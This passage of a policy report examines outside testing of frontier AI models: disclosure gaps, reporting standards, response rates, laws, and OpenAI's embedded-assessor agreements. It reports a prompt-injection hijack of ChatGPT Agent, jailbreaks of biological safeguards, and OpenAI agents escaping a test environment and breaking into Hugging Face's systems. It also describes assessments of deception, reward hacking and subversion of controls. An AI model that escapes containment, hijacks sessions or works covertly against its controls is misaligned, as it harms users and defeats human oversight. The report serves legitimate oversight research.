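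These figures cover safety tests by anyone, including the developer, so the share of models with a published outside test is at most 3.6% and probably lower. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, though the companies may have tested some of them privately. A simple count also gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship, and a fair comparison with American developers would require counting their minor releases too.

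AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and can use tools, have a similar gap. The 2025 edition of the MIT AI Agent Index covers 30 of them. It found no information on third-party testing for 23, and no internal safety results for 25. Many agents run on another company's model. Even if outsiders have tested that model, the agent can have weaknesses that the model alone does not, for instance in how it stores passwords or reads web pages.

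Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about subjects that include training data, computing power and the effects of a model after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had added new companies and changed some of the indicators, which could account for part of the fall. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The overall score is a weak guide to outside testing, because a company can earn many points by describing its training data.

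### Chemical and biological tests under STREAM

Even when a developer publishes a result, readers may not be able to interpret it. STREAM, a reporting standard from 2025, lists what they would need. The current version covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological risks and has 28 criteria in six groups:

- which threat the test relates to, and what score would be a cause for concern
- how the authors built and graded the test
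- which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards and tools
- the scores, with a measure of uncertainty
- a comparison, usually with human experts
- what the developer concludes, and what evidence would change its mind

Some criteria are alternatives, for example for human and automatic graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the spring 2025 release reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report independently, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

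The next table shows the best result for each developer, counting criteria that the report met at least in part.

| Report | Test with the highest share | Criteria met at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | A set of laboratory biology tasks | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology troubleshooting, and a test of knowledge related to weapons | 5 of 19 (26%) |

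Reporting also varied within a single document. On another biological test, the o3 report met only eight of 22 criteria. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met in at least one of the three reports, so each company could improve a good deal by adopting its rivals' reporting practices. No report met the other seven, which include printing a sample question, fully describing how the developer got the best performance from its model, and specifying what result would prove the developer's conclusion wrong.

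Such details can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on an easier version of SecureBio's virology test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio ran the harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The first version had probably become too easy to separate the two models. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which was published after the o3 report, but it could have warned readers about the limits of the easier test.

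Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its capabilities were worrying. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that Gemini outscored them on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The virology comparison is rough because the humans took the harder version of the test.

Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example. Readers could not tell whether the model had recalled well-known facts or planned several difficult steps, which would imply very different risks.

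The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so reports from other developers would probably have done worse. All three came out before the standard existed, and the companies may have improved since. McCaslin was the lead author of the standard, which may have made the researchers more inclined to treat each criterion as important. The comparison leaves out red-teaming and trials with human participants, which developers often give to outsiders. A developer could also report a badly designed test in enough detail to satisfy every criterion.

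The reviews also rank the developers differently. Anthropic came first overall in the summer 2026 safety index, and OpenAI did best in the index's risk assessment domain. Google's biological reporting was the weakest of the three in the STREAM comparison. Yet Google had the highest average for reporting social impacts in the study by Reuel and colleagues, where Anthropic had the lowest of four large developers. The reviews cover different models and dates, and also different subjects. A developer can be open about its tests for deception and publish almost nothing about its electricity use, so anyone who claims that one company is "more transparent" than another needs to specify the subject.

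### What a complete entry would contain

STREAM covers the technical side of a test. Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed a complementary six-part checklist in *Audit Cards* (2025) for reporting the circumstances of an evaluation. Apollo Research's test of GPT-6 Astra can serve as an example.

| Part of the card | What a complete entry for Apollo's test would include |
|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Apollo Research, its relevant expertise and any ties to OpenAI |
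| Evaluation scope | Sabotage and concealment, and related risks that Apollo did not examine |
| Methodology | The six simulated environments, the number of runs and how Apollo judged them |
| Resource access | Three days with a near-final version, and what Apollo could see of its reasoning |
| Process integrity | Who chose the methods, who paid and who could change the published text |
| Review mechanisms | Who checked the findings, how OpenAI responded and whether Apollo examined any fix |

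OpenAI's system card covers scope, methods and access fairly well. Readers have to look to other sources, such as OpenAI's post on external testing or its survey answers, for information about payment or control of the text. Those sources describe the company's general practice, which may differ from the terms for a particular test.

The last part of the card is the hardest to fill in from public documents. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the existing evaluation reports they examined left out important context, including the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. The developer's response also comes after the test, so a tester who publishes on launch day may not yet know what the developer will do.

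A card like this would fit on one page per outside tester, and most entries would need only a sentence. It would be just as useful for outside tests of legal advice or bias, where readers also need to know who judged the answers and whether the developer could alter the findings.

### How often developers document a response

The largest study of developers' responses is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on November 18, 2026. Stephen Casper and three co-authors wrote it for the Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from these reports, then looked for public evidence that a company or policymaker had acted on the most serious ones.

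| Stage | Findings | Share of the group it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct findings in 449 reports | 1,120 | – |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | 18.8% of 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | 84.8% of 211 |
| With a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 25 | 14.0% of 179 |
| Without one | 154 | 86.0% of 179 |

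To count as adverse, a finding had to be based on evidence, point to a possible safety hazard of a kind that developers recognise in their own safety frameworks, and concern a model or developer that the researchers could identify. A result about an unnamed model would not qualify, because nobody could check how its developer had responded.

The researchers also set a strict standard for responses. The company had to make a specific change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It also had to publicly document the change and explicitly attribute it to the outside finding. A general statement that the company had "strengthened its safeguards after external testing" would probably fail, since it identifies neither the change nor the finding.

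So the 86.0% may include findings that developers acted on. A developer might have fixed a problem without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the outsider. The company's staff might have found the same flaw first. Some developers also require outside testers to keep their findings secret. The Future of Life Institute describes a programme in which OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards. Participants had to keep their prompts, their findings and their communications with OpenAI confidential. OpenAI could have fixed any flaw they found without creating a public record that a researcher could count.

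In other cases the developer may not have needed to do anything new. When Irregular reported that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, OpenAI had already planned safeguards against misuse for hacking, which address the danger but were not a response to the report. A developer may also replace a faulty model with a better one or decide that a test was misleading. It could still publish its reasons, as OpenAI did when it rejected some of the recommendations on gpt-oss.

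If the 25 documented responses are real, the true rate of response could therefore be anywhere from 14.0% to 100%. For example, if developers had fixed half of the other 154 problems without saying so, they would have responded to 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. Nobody outside the companies can tell where in this range the rate lies. This is a problem for customers and regulators, who cannot distinguish an undocumented fix from no fix.

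A response can also meet the study's definition if the company documents a change but the tester hasn't confirmed that it worked. OpenAI's statement that it had fixed UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 may well qualify, although Transformer reported that UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards.

The Belfer Center researchers also looked for effects on policy. They found effects for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19.0%), but only one of the 40 involved binding action. Outsiders' findings thus seem to have had little visible effect on rules that developers must follow, although policymakers can take months or years to act and may not cite everything that influenced them.

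The study included only adverse findings that fit the hazards in developers' safety frameworks, so it can't show how often developers respond to findings about ordinary errors or social impacts. The European broadcasters' findings about news answers, for instance, would probably not qualify. The response rate for such findings could be higher, since wrong answers drive away customers, or lower, since no framework requires developers to act on them.

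### The flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer and visits websites on a person's behalf. CAISI had early access to the product, which helped its team understand the design, and later tested the released version. In July 2025 the team found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using in a session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

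CAISI's team at first thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. After more analysis, they got past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection. The combined attack worked about half the time. This is a good argument for giving testers time to follow up their results, since CAISI might have reported the flaws as harmless if it had stopped after its first assessment.

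OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. Its account gives the tester, the product, the danger, the success rate and the repair time, but leaves out the technical steps an attacker would need. It doesn't mention whether CAISI tested the repaired version. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a short notice from the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms that the work led to "concrete security improvements". It refers readers to the companies' posts for details, so the one-day figure comes only from OpenAI.

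In the same post, OpenAI describes a longer collaboration with UK AISI on safeguards against biological misuse. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. UK AISI attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product's software, changed how it enforced its policies, or retrained the classifiers that look for dangerous requests.

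This arrangement produced better evidence than a single repair would have, because the tester could see whether each round of changes made its work harder. According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak required sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. But OpenAI doesn't say exactly how many reports there were or how many remained unresolved, so readers can't calculate a response rate even for this unusually open case.

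These cases also can't be taken as typical. OpenAI had an obvious reason to publish an account of a government team finding a serious flaw that the company fixed in a day. It would have had much less reason to write about a flaw that took six months to fix. Both cases also involved security, where a tester can demonstrate an attack and an engineer can often block it. If a model gives worse medical advice in one language than in another, there may be no quick fix, and the developer might need to retrain the model and test its answers again.

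### What developers can reasonably keep back

OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT Agent flaws shows that a developer can be informative without publishing everything. Developers have good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker, such as biological scenarios and unfixed software flaws, and test questions that a later model might learn. Some methods belong to the tester or involve classified information, so the developer may have no right to release them.

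Protecting trade secrets is a stronger reason to withhold some details than others. A detailed account of how a safeguard works could help a competitor as well as an attacker, and a developer that expected to lose such information might stop inviting outside testers. But the number of days a tester had, or the share of harmful requests a model refused, reveals very little about how the developer built the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, addresses theft of intellectual property, tampering with models and their use as weapons. These risks are serious reasons to vet testers and protect the systems they use, but much weaker reasons to withhold the testers' conclusions.

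Readers have good reason to want those conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge developers' safety claims, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. A shopper doesn't need a food company's recipe to trust an inspection, but does need to know that an inspector visited and whether the factory passed.

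*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes several levels of disclosure for assessments by outsiders who work inside a developer. At the lowest level, the public never learns that an assessment took place. At the second, the evaluator reveals the developer's name and the assessment's purpose and dates, but not the findings. This level protects secrets and reduces legal and reputational risks, but gives the public only limited assurance. It could even mislead people, because many will assume that a company would not announce a review it had failed.

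The same paper describes a rule for publishing findings that resembles a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The developer could remove information that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. If the evaluator and the developer still disagreed, they could publish the disagreement alongside the findings.

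The exception for commercially sensitive information is the weak point of this rule. Almost any bad result could cost a developer customers, so a company could call it commercially sensitive and do what the rule forbids. To prevent this, the exception would have to be limited to information such as designs and methods. It would also help if testers told readers whether the removed material affects their conclusions, as SecureBio does, because a developer would then gain less by removing an inconvenient result.

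STREAM takes a similar approach. A developer can print a sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out, so readers can still see how hard it is and what kind of reasoning it requires. If even that is too risky, the developer can get credit for a withheld detail by having a third party confirm it. Reed and colleagues note that publishing one question from a private test would reveal little of the test to future models.

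A developer could likewise report its response to outside findings without helping an attacker. For example, a hypothetical system card might say that an outside tester reported 12 serious weaknesses, and that the developer fixed nine before launch, fixed two afterwards, and accepted the last one because another safeguard covered it. It might add that the tester checked seven of the fixes. This would reveal no method of attack or trade secret, and it would show readers that only the developer had vouched for four of the 11 fixes.

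For ordinary errors and social impacts, most of the reasons for secrecy are weaker still. Publishing that a model gets 3% of questions about tax deadlines wrong, or that it rates some applicants lower because of their names, would not help anyone build a weapon. Testers may need to keep most of their questions private, and they must protect any real patients or workers whose details they use. They could still publish the topics they tested, the error rates and a few examples, and the developer could publish what it changed in response.

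## What laws, pledges and embedded assessors add

Developers still decide most of what they publish about outside testing, but they have less freedom than they once did. The EU and several American states have adopted rules on frontier models, six companies signed an agreement at the White House in September 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let evaluators work inside their offices. The questions to ask of each are whether outsiders must test the model, which risks they must examine, and what the developer must publish.

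### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring outside tests. Developers that sign it must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if its new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Developers that don't sign must show compliance with the EU AI Act another way.

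The tests concern systemic risks, which come from highly capable models and could affect people across the EU. Every signatory must assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights, so a serious enough pattern of discrimination or leaked personal data could qualify. The code lists making things up and discriminatory bias among the tendencies that can give rise to a systemic risk. But the developer makes the first judgment about whether a problem is systemic, and most ordinary errors, such as an invented court case that causes trouble for one lawyer, would not be.

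Signatories send their full report on a model to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish a summary only if the public needs one to help assess or reduce the risks.

California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply with this last requirement by saying so.

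The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers a single incident in which a model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. If a model's wrong advice about a medicine harmed 60 people over a year, the definition wouldn't apply, because each case would be a separate incident and bad advice isn't on the list. A model that rated thousands of job applicants unfairly would also fall outside the definition.

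New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, so it too relies on published frameworks and concerns disasters that cause mass casualties or billion-dollar losses. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* lists neither law among the American laws and bills on independent verification.

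Illinois goes further with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. Starting in 2028, it requires large frontier developers to hire an outsider each year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The auditor must be competent and financially independent of the frontier companies. However, a compliance audit is different from a test of a model. An auditor could confirm that a developer had done everything it promised about catastrophic risks without testing the model on tax questions.

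President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying it accepted "independent assessments of our safety controls". That phrase doesn't specify which risks the controls must address or how much the public will learn about them.

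| Instrument | Must outsiders test? | Which risks? | What must the developer publish? | Ordinary errors and social impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | Four named systemic risks and any others the developer identifies | A summary, where necessary | Covered only if they amount to a systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | No | Catastrophic risks | A framework, and a report on each new model that covers outsiders' part | Not covered |
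| New York RAISE Act | No | Catastrophic risks | A framework | Not covered |
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly audit of compliance, from 2028 | Catastrophic risks | A framework that describes the use of third parties | Not covered |
| White House Accord | An external auditor, by voluntary promise | "Safety controls" | Nothing that a court could enforce | Unclear |

Some American measures cover a wider range of risks but require less of developers. In May 2026 Connecticut passed a bill for a pilot in which up to five approved organisations will check AI systems against the state's standards on risk and harm. Companies can choose whether to take part. California's SB 813 creates an official designation for independent evaluators without requiring developers to hire one. Under a bill introduced in Ohio, licensed evaluators could choose which risks to assess, but the licence would be voluntary. By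 contrast, two federal proposals for outside assessments every six months concern catastrophic risks.

*Key Institutional Considerations* criticises the focus on a model's most dangerous abilities because organisations that use AI need evidence about how it performs in their own work. A model might draft emails for one customer and screen job applicants for another, and perhaps only the second use needs an independent check. A law limited to the most dangerous abilities would not distinguish between the two uses.

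Lawmakers could fairly reply that a frontier AI law need not cover every harm, because other laws already cover many everyday ones. For example, an employer that unlawfully rejects applicants can face a discrimination claim whether or not it used a model. But such claims usually come after someone has suffered the harm, and they don't require anyone to test the model before release.

### What developers promise in their own frameworks

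California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. If a developer's framework included a firm promise to use outside testers, the state might be able to enforce it.

The largest developers make only conditional commitments to outside testing. Anthropic's framework provides for evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind includes external evaluations "as appropriate". A developer that invited no outside testers could argue that it had kept any of these promises. None of them requires outside replication, in which outsiders repeat a developer's tests to check the results.

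In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, found similar vagueness across the industry. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their rivals.

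Most of the companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their frameworks tended to focus on categories chosen in advance, such as weapons and hacking. A developer that asks outside testers only about risks it has already identified is unlikely to learn about others. Independent oversight inside the companies was also weak, and seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

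These scores measure what companies promise, and their practice can be better or worse. OpenAI used more outside testers for GPT-6 Astra than its pledge to use them "when available and feasible" required. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published new frameworks since the study.

### From a three-week pilot to the September pledges

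Embedded assessors work inside a company with access to some of its systems, staff and documents, so they can check what it does as well as what it promises. METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026, at Anthropic. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

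A second assessment followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to investigate. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. The researchers couldn't question the model involved or directly examine data from the affected infrastructure. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was sometimes wrong or overconfident.

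Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face incident to argue that outsiders need to be involved earlier. The incident happened well before outsiders usually receive a final checkpoint, so even an excellent test of that checkpoint would have come too late. A model used inside a company might also interfere with the training of its successor. Whether anyone would notice depends partly on the company's monitoring, which a tester can't judge by sending the model questions from outside.

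On September 12, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised that his company would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no comparable commitment.

Accenture, Anthropic's partner in its programme, will help build a full-service evaluation practice, according to *Key Institutional Considerations*. Readers can't tell from the partnership alone which risks the evaluators will examine or what they may publish. Disagreements over publishing findings have already raised doubts about how independent embedded evaluations will be.

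### What OpenAI asked for and what it agreed to

OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessors on September 22. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document lists four areas of work and seven principles. One area is the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments, built from specific claims and evidence, that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the argument, whether staff followed the safety case's conditions, and whether training rewards deception.

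Assessors would also test safeguards by trying to bypass them with jailbreaks and checking whether the safeguards stop a model from giving meaningful help with hacking or biological threats. They would test whether AI agents can get around their access controls as well.

OpenAI defines a safety claim broadly, as a specific assertion about a model that bears on its safety. A claim that Astra gives sound advice on drug interactions would qualify. But the examples in these two areas are deception, hacking, biology and agents that exceed their limits, all of which outsiders were already testing.

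OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, 2026. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies the behavior of AI systems. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

| Assessor | Scope | Time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports, after possible redactions |
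| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One phase agreed; a second assessment under discussion | Checkpoints, test transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after possible redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for 2027 | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | A report that leaves out results on internal-only models |
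| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | A continuing collaboration | Internal models and systems | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says its team will investigate whether training encourages a model to subvert OpenAI's controls, whether demanding tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo Research considers it essential that OpenAI lets it publicly explain the limits of its work.

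OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. A stricter rule covers what Apollo learns from staff. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was out of action for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

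Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of an assessor's terms. From early December, Transluce's staff will be able to use at least one model that OpenAI keeps for internal use and read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what it received and how any refusal affected its conclusions. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace.

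Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also bars publishing any results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, so Transluce can warn the board, but not the public, about such a model.

METR's agreement with OpenAI is narrower than the work METR had proposed. In October, METR outlined a broad survey of how a developer's agents might misbehave, ideally with access comparable to that of an employee working on similar questions. The agreed assessment covers a single training run, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it is "less expansive". Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments.

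### The critics' case and OpenAI's reply

Critics argue that the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The blog thezvi welcomes the four projects but points out that none of them is mainly meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

In an NPR report, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees. These are probably Apollo and Transluce, since OpenAI mentions access to researchers in both agreements. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also said that none of the assessors can read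 OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

Mother Jones also reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and the employees they can speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Transluce confirms that OpenAI must approve its embedded staff. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, though OpenAI could use the same power to keep out a persistent critic.

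OpenAI had also dismissed three safety employees. According to thezvi, the stated reason was improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration, and all three had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for the outside investigators. He wrote that the promise of employee-like access was "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors still negotiating for small improvements in access.

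The three former employees have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also saw from the inside how it dealt with outsiders. Whether or not OpenAI was right to dismiss them, other employees may become more cautious about what they tell an assessor. That would especially weaken embedded assessments, because staff can point out problems that an outsider wouldn't know to look for.

Responding to the criticism of its programme, OpenAI said in a statement to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can seek official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

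*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests vetting assessors and restricting what they can take away, and these limits are easy to defend. Security is a weaker reason to require advance approval of conversations, since the assessors have already passed OpenAI's checks and must submit their reports for redaction.

### Comparison with the Evaluator Forum's conditions

OpenAI is right that no binding standard exists, but it did have a public list of minimum conditions to work from. The AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, on September 18, two months before the agreements. Its more than 100 signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as Jacob Steinhardt, who heads Transluce but signed in a personal capacity. The letter calls for employee-level access, which is more than Transluce accepted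 in November.

| Condition in the letter | OpenAI's November terms |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, keep editorial control and take no payment that depends on findings | Transluce meets most of this; OpenAI approves its staff |
| Several organisations cover a range of priority risks and can report disagreements | Four organisations, all working on alignment, safeguards or monitoring |
| Evaluators can publish findings and speak freely to the board; redactions protect only specified interests | Transluce can go to a board committee, but can't publish on internal-only models |
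| The company can't retaliate over unflattering findings | Transluce's published terms mention no legal protection |
| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Not met, according to Transluce |

The letter would allow a company to redact information to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and only through a time-limited process. Transluce's agreement also lets OpenAI request the removal of "other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public, so how much readers see depends heavily on how OpenAI uses that right. Transluce can at least tell readers if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

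Independence is hardest to judge in Goodfire's case. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may suggest independence, but Goodfire's findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the work resembles technical help more than an inspection. For Accenture, readers would need to know what other work it does with Anthropic, because the letter rules out evaluators that do other significant business with the developer.

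The letter describes its conditions as a minimum. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* goes further and recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a published response from the developer to the recommendations. Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months are fixed periods. Their assessments could reveal a great deal about OpenAI in the winter of 2026–27, but its models and controls may be quite different by the following summer.

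### Whether embedding widens the range of risks

Embedded assessors mostly look more deeply at risks outsiders were already examining. In GPT-6 Astra's eight-column tally, all four agreements would fall mainly under deception and misalignment, where UK AISI and Apollo had already tested Astra. Factual accuracy, medical advice, bias, privacy and labour don't appear in the descriptions of the agreements.

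Transluce's review will make one small addition, because the OpenAI alignment tests it covers are meant to detect manipulation as well as deception and reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task properly). No outsider examined Astra for manipulation, according to its system card. But Transluce will be judging the quality of the tests, and its findings may not tell readers how manipulative a particular model is.

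The agreements do widen outside testing in other respects. Assessors will see models during training and internal use. Transluce's review also provides an outside check of OpenAI's own safety tests. The Future of Life Institute couldn't find such a check for any of nine flagship models. If OpenAI's tests miss a common form of deception, Transluce might find the gap even if every reported score is accurate.

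Nobody outside OpenAI can study a training run or an internal monitor without the company's help, which is a good reason to start embedded assessments with these subjects. The same reason applies to social impacts such as electricity use and labour, where outsiders also depend on the developer's records. An assessor could check the developer's claims about fair pay against a sample of contracts and payments, without seeing the model's weights or any dangerous information. But even proposals to expand embedded assessments tend to focus on severe risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, for example, suggests also assessing how developers protect model weights and whether they comply with any future agreement to slow development.

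Working inside a developer would help an assessor less with some ordinary errors. *Key Institutional Considerations* points out that information about what happens when people use AI is often held by the organisations that deploy it or not collected at all. An assessor at OpenAI couldn't see whether nurses at a particular hospital acted on a wrong dose, but could read complaints and see which known errors OpenAI had decided to accept at launch.

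OpenAI and Transluce plan for their early 2027 follow-up to include information on how test results inform release decisions. An assessor with access to that information could also find out whether factual errors have ever delayed a launch, but the follow-up, as the two organisations describe it, covers only alignment.
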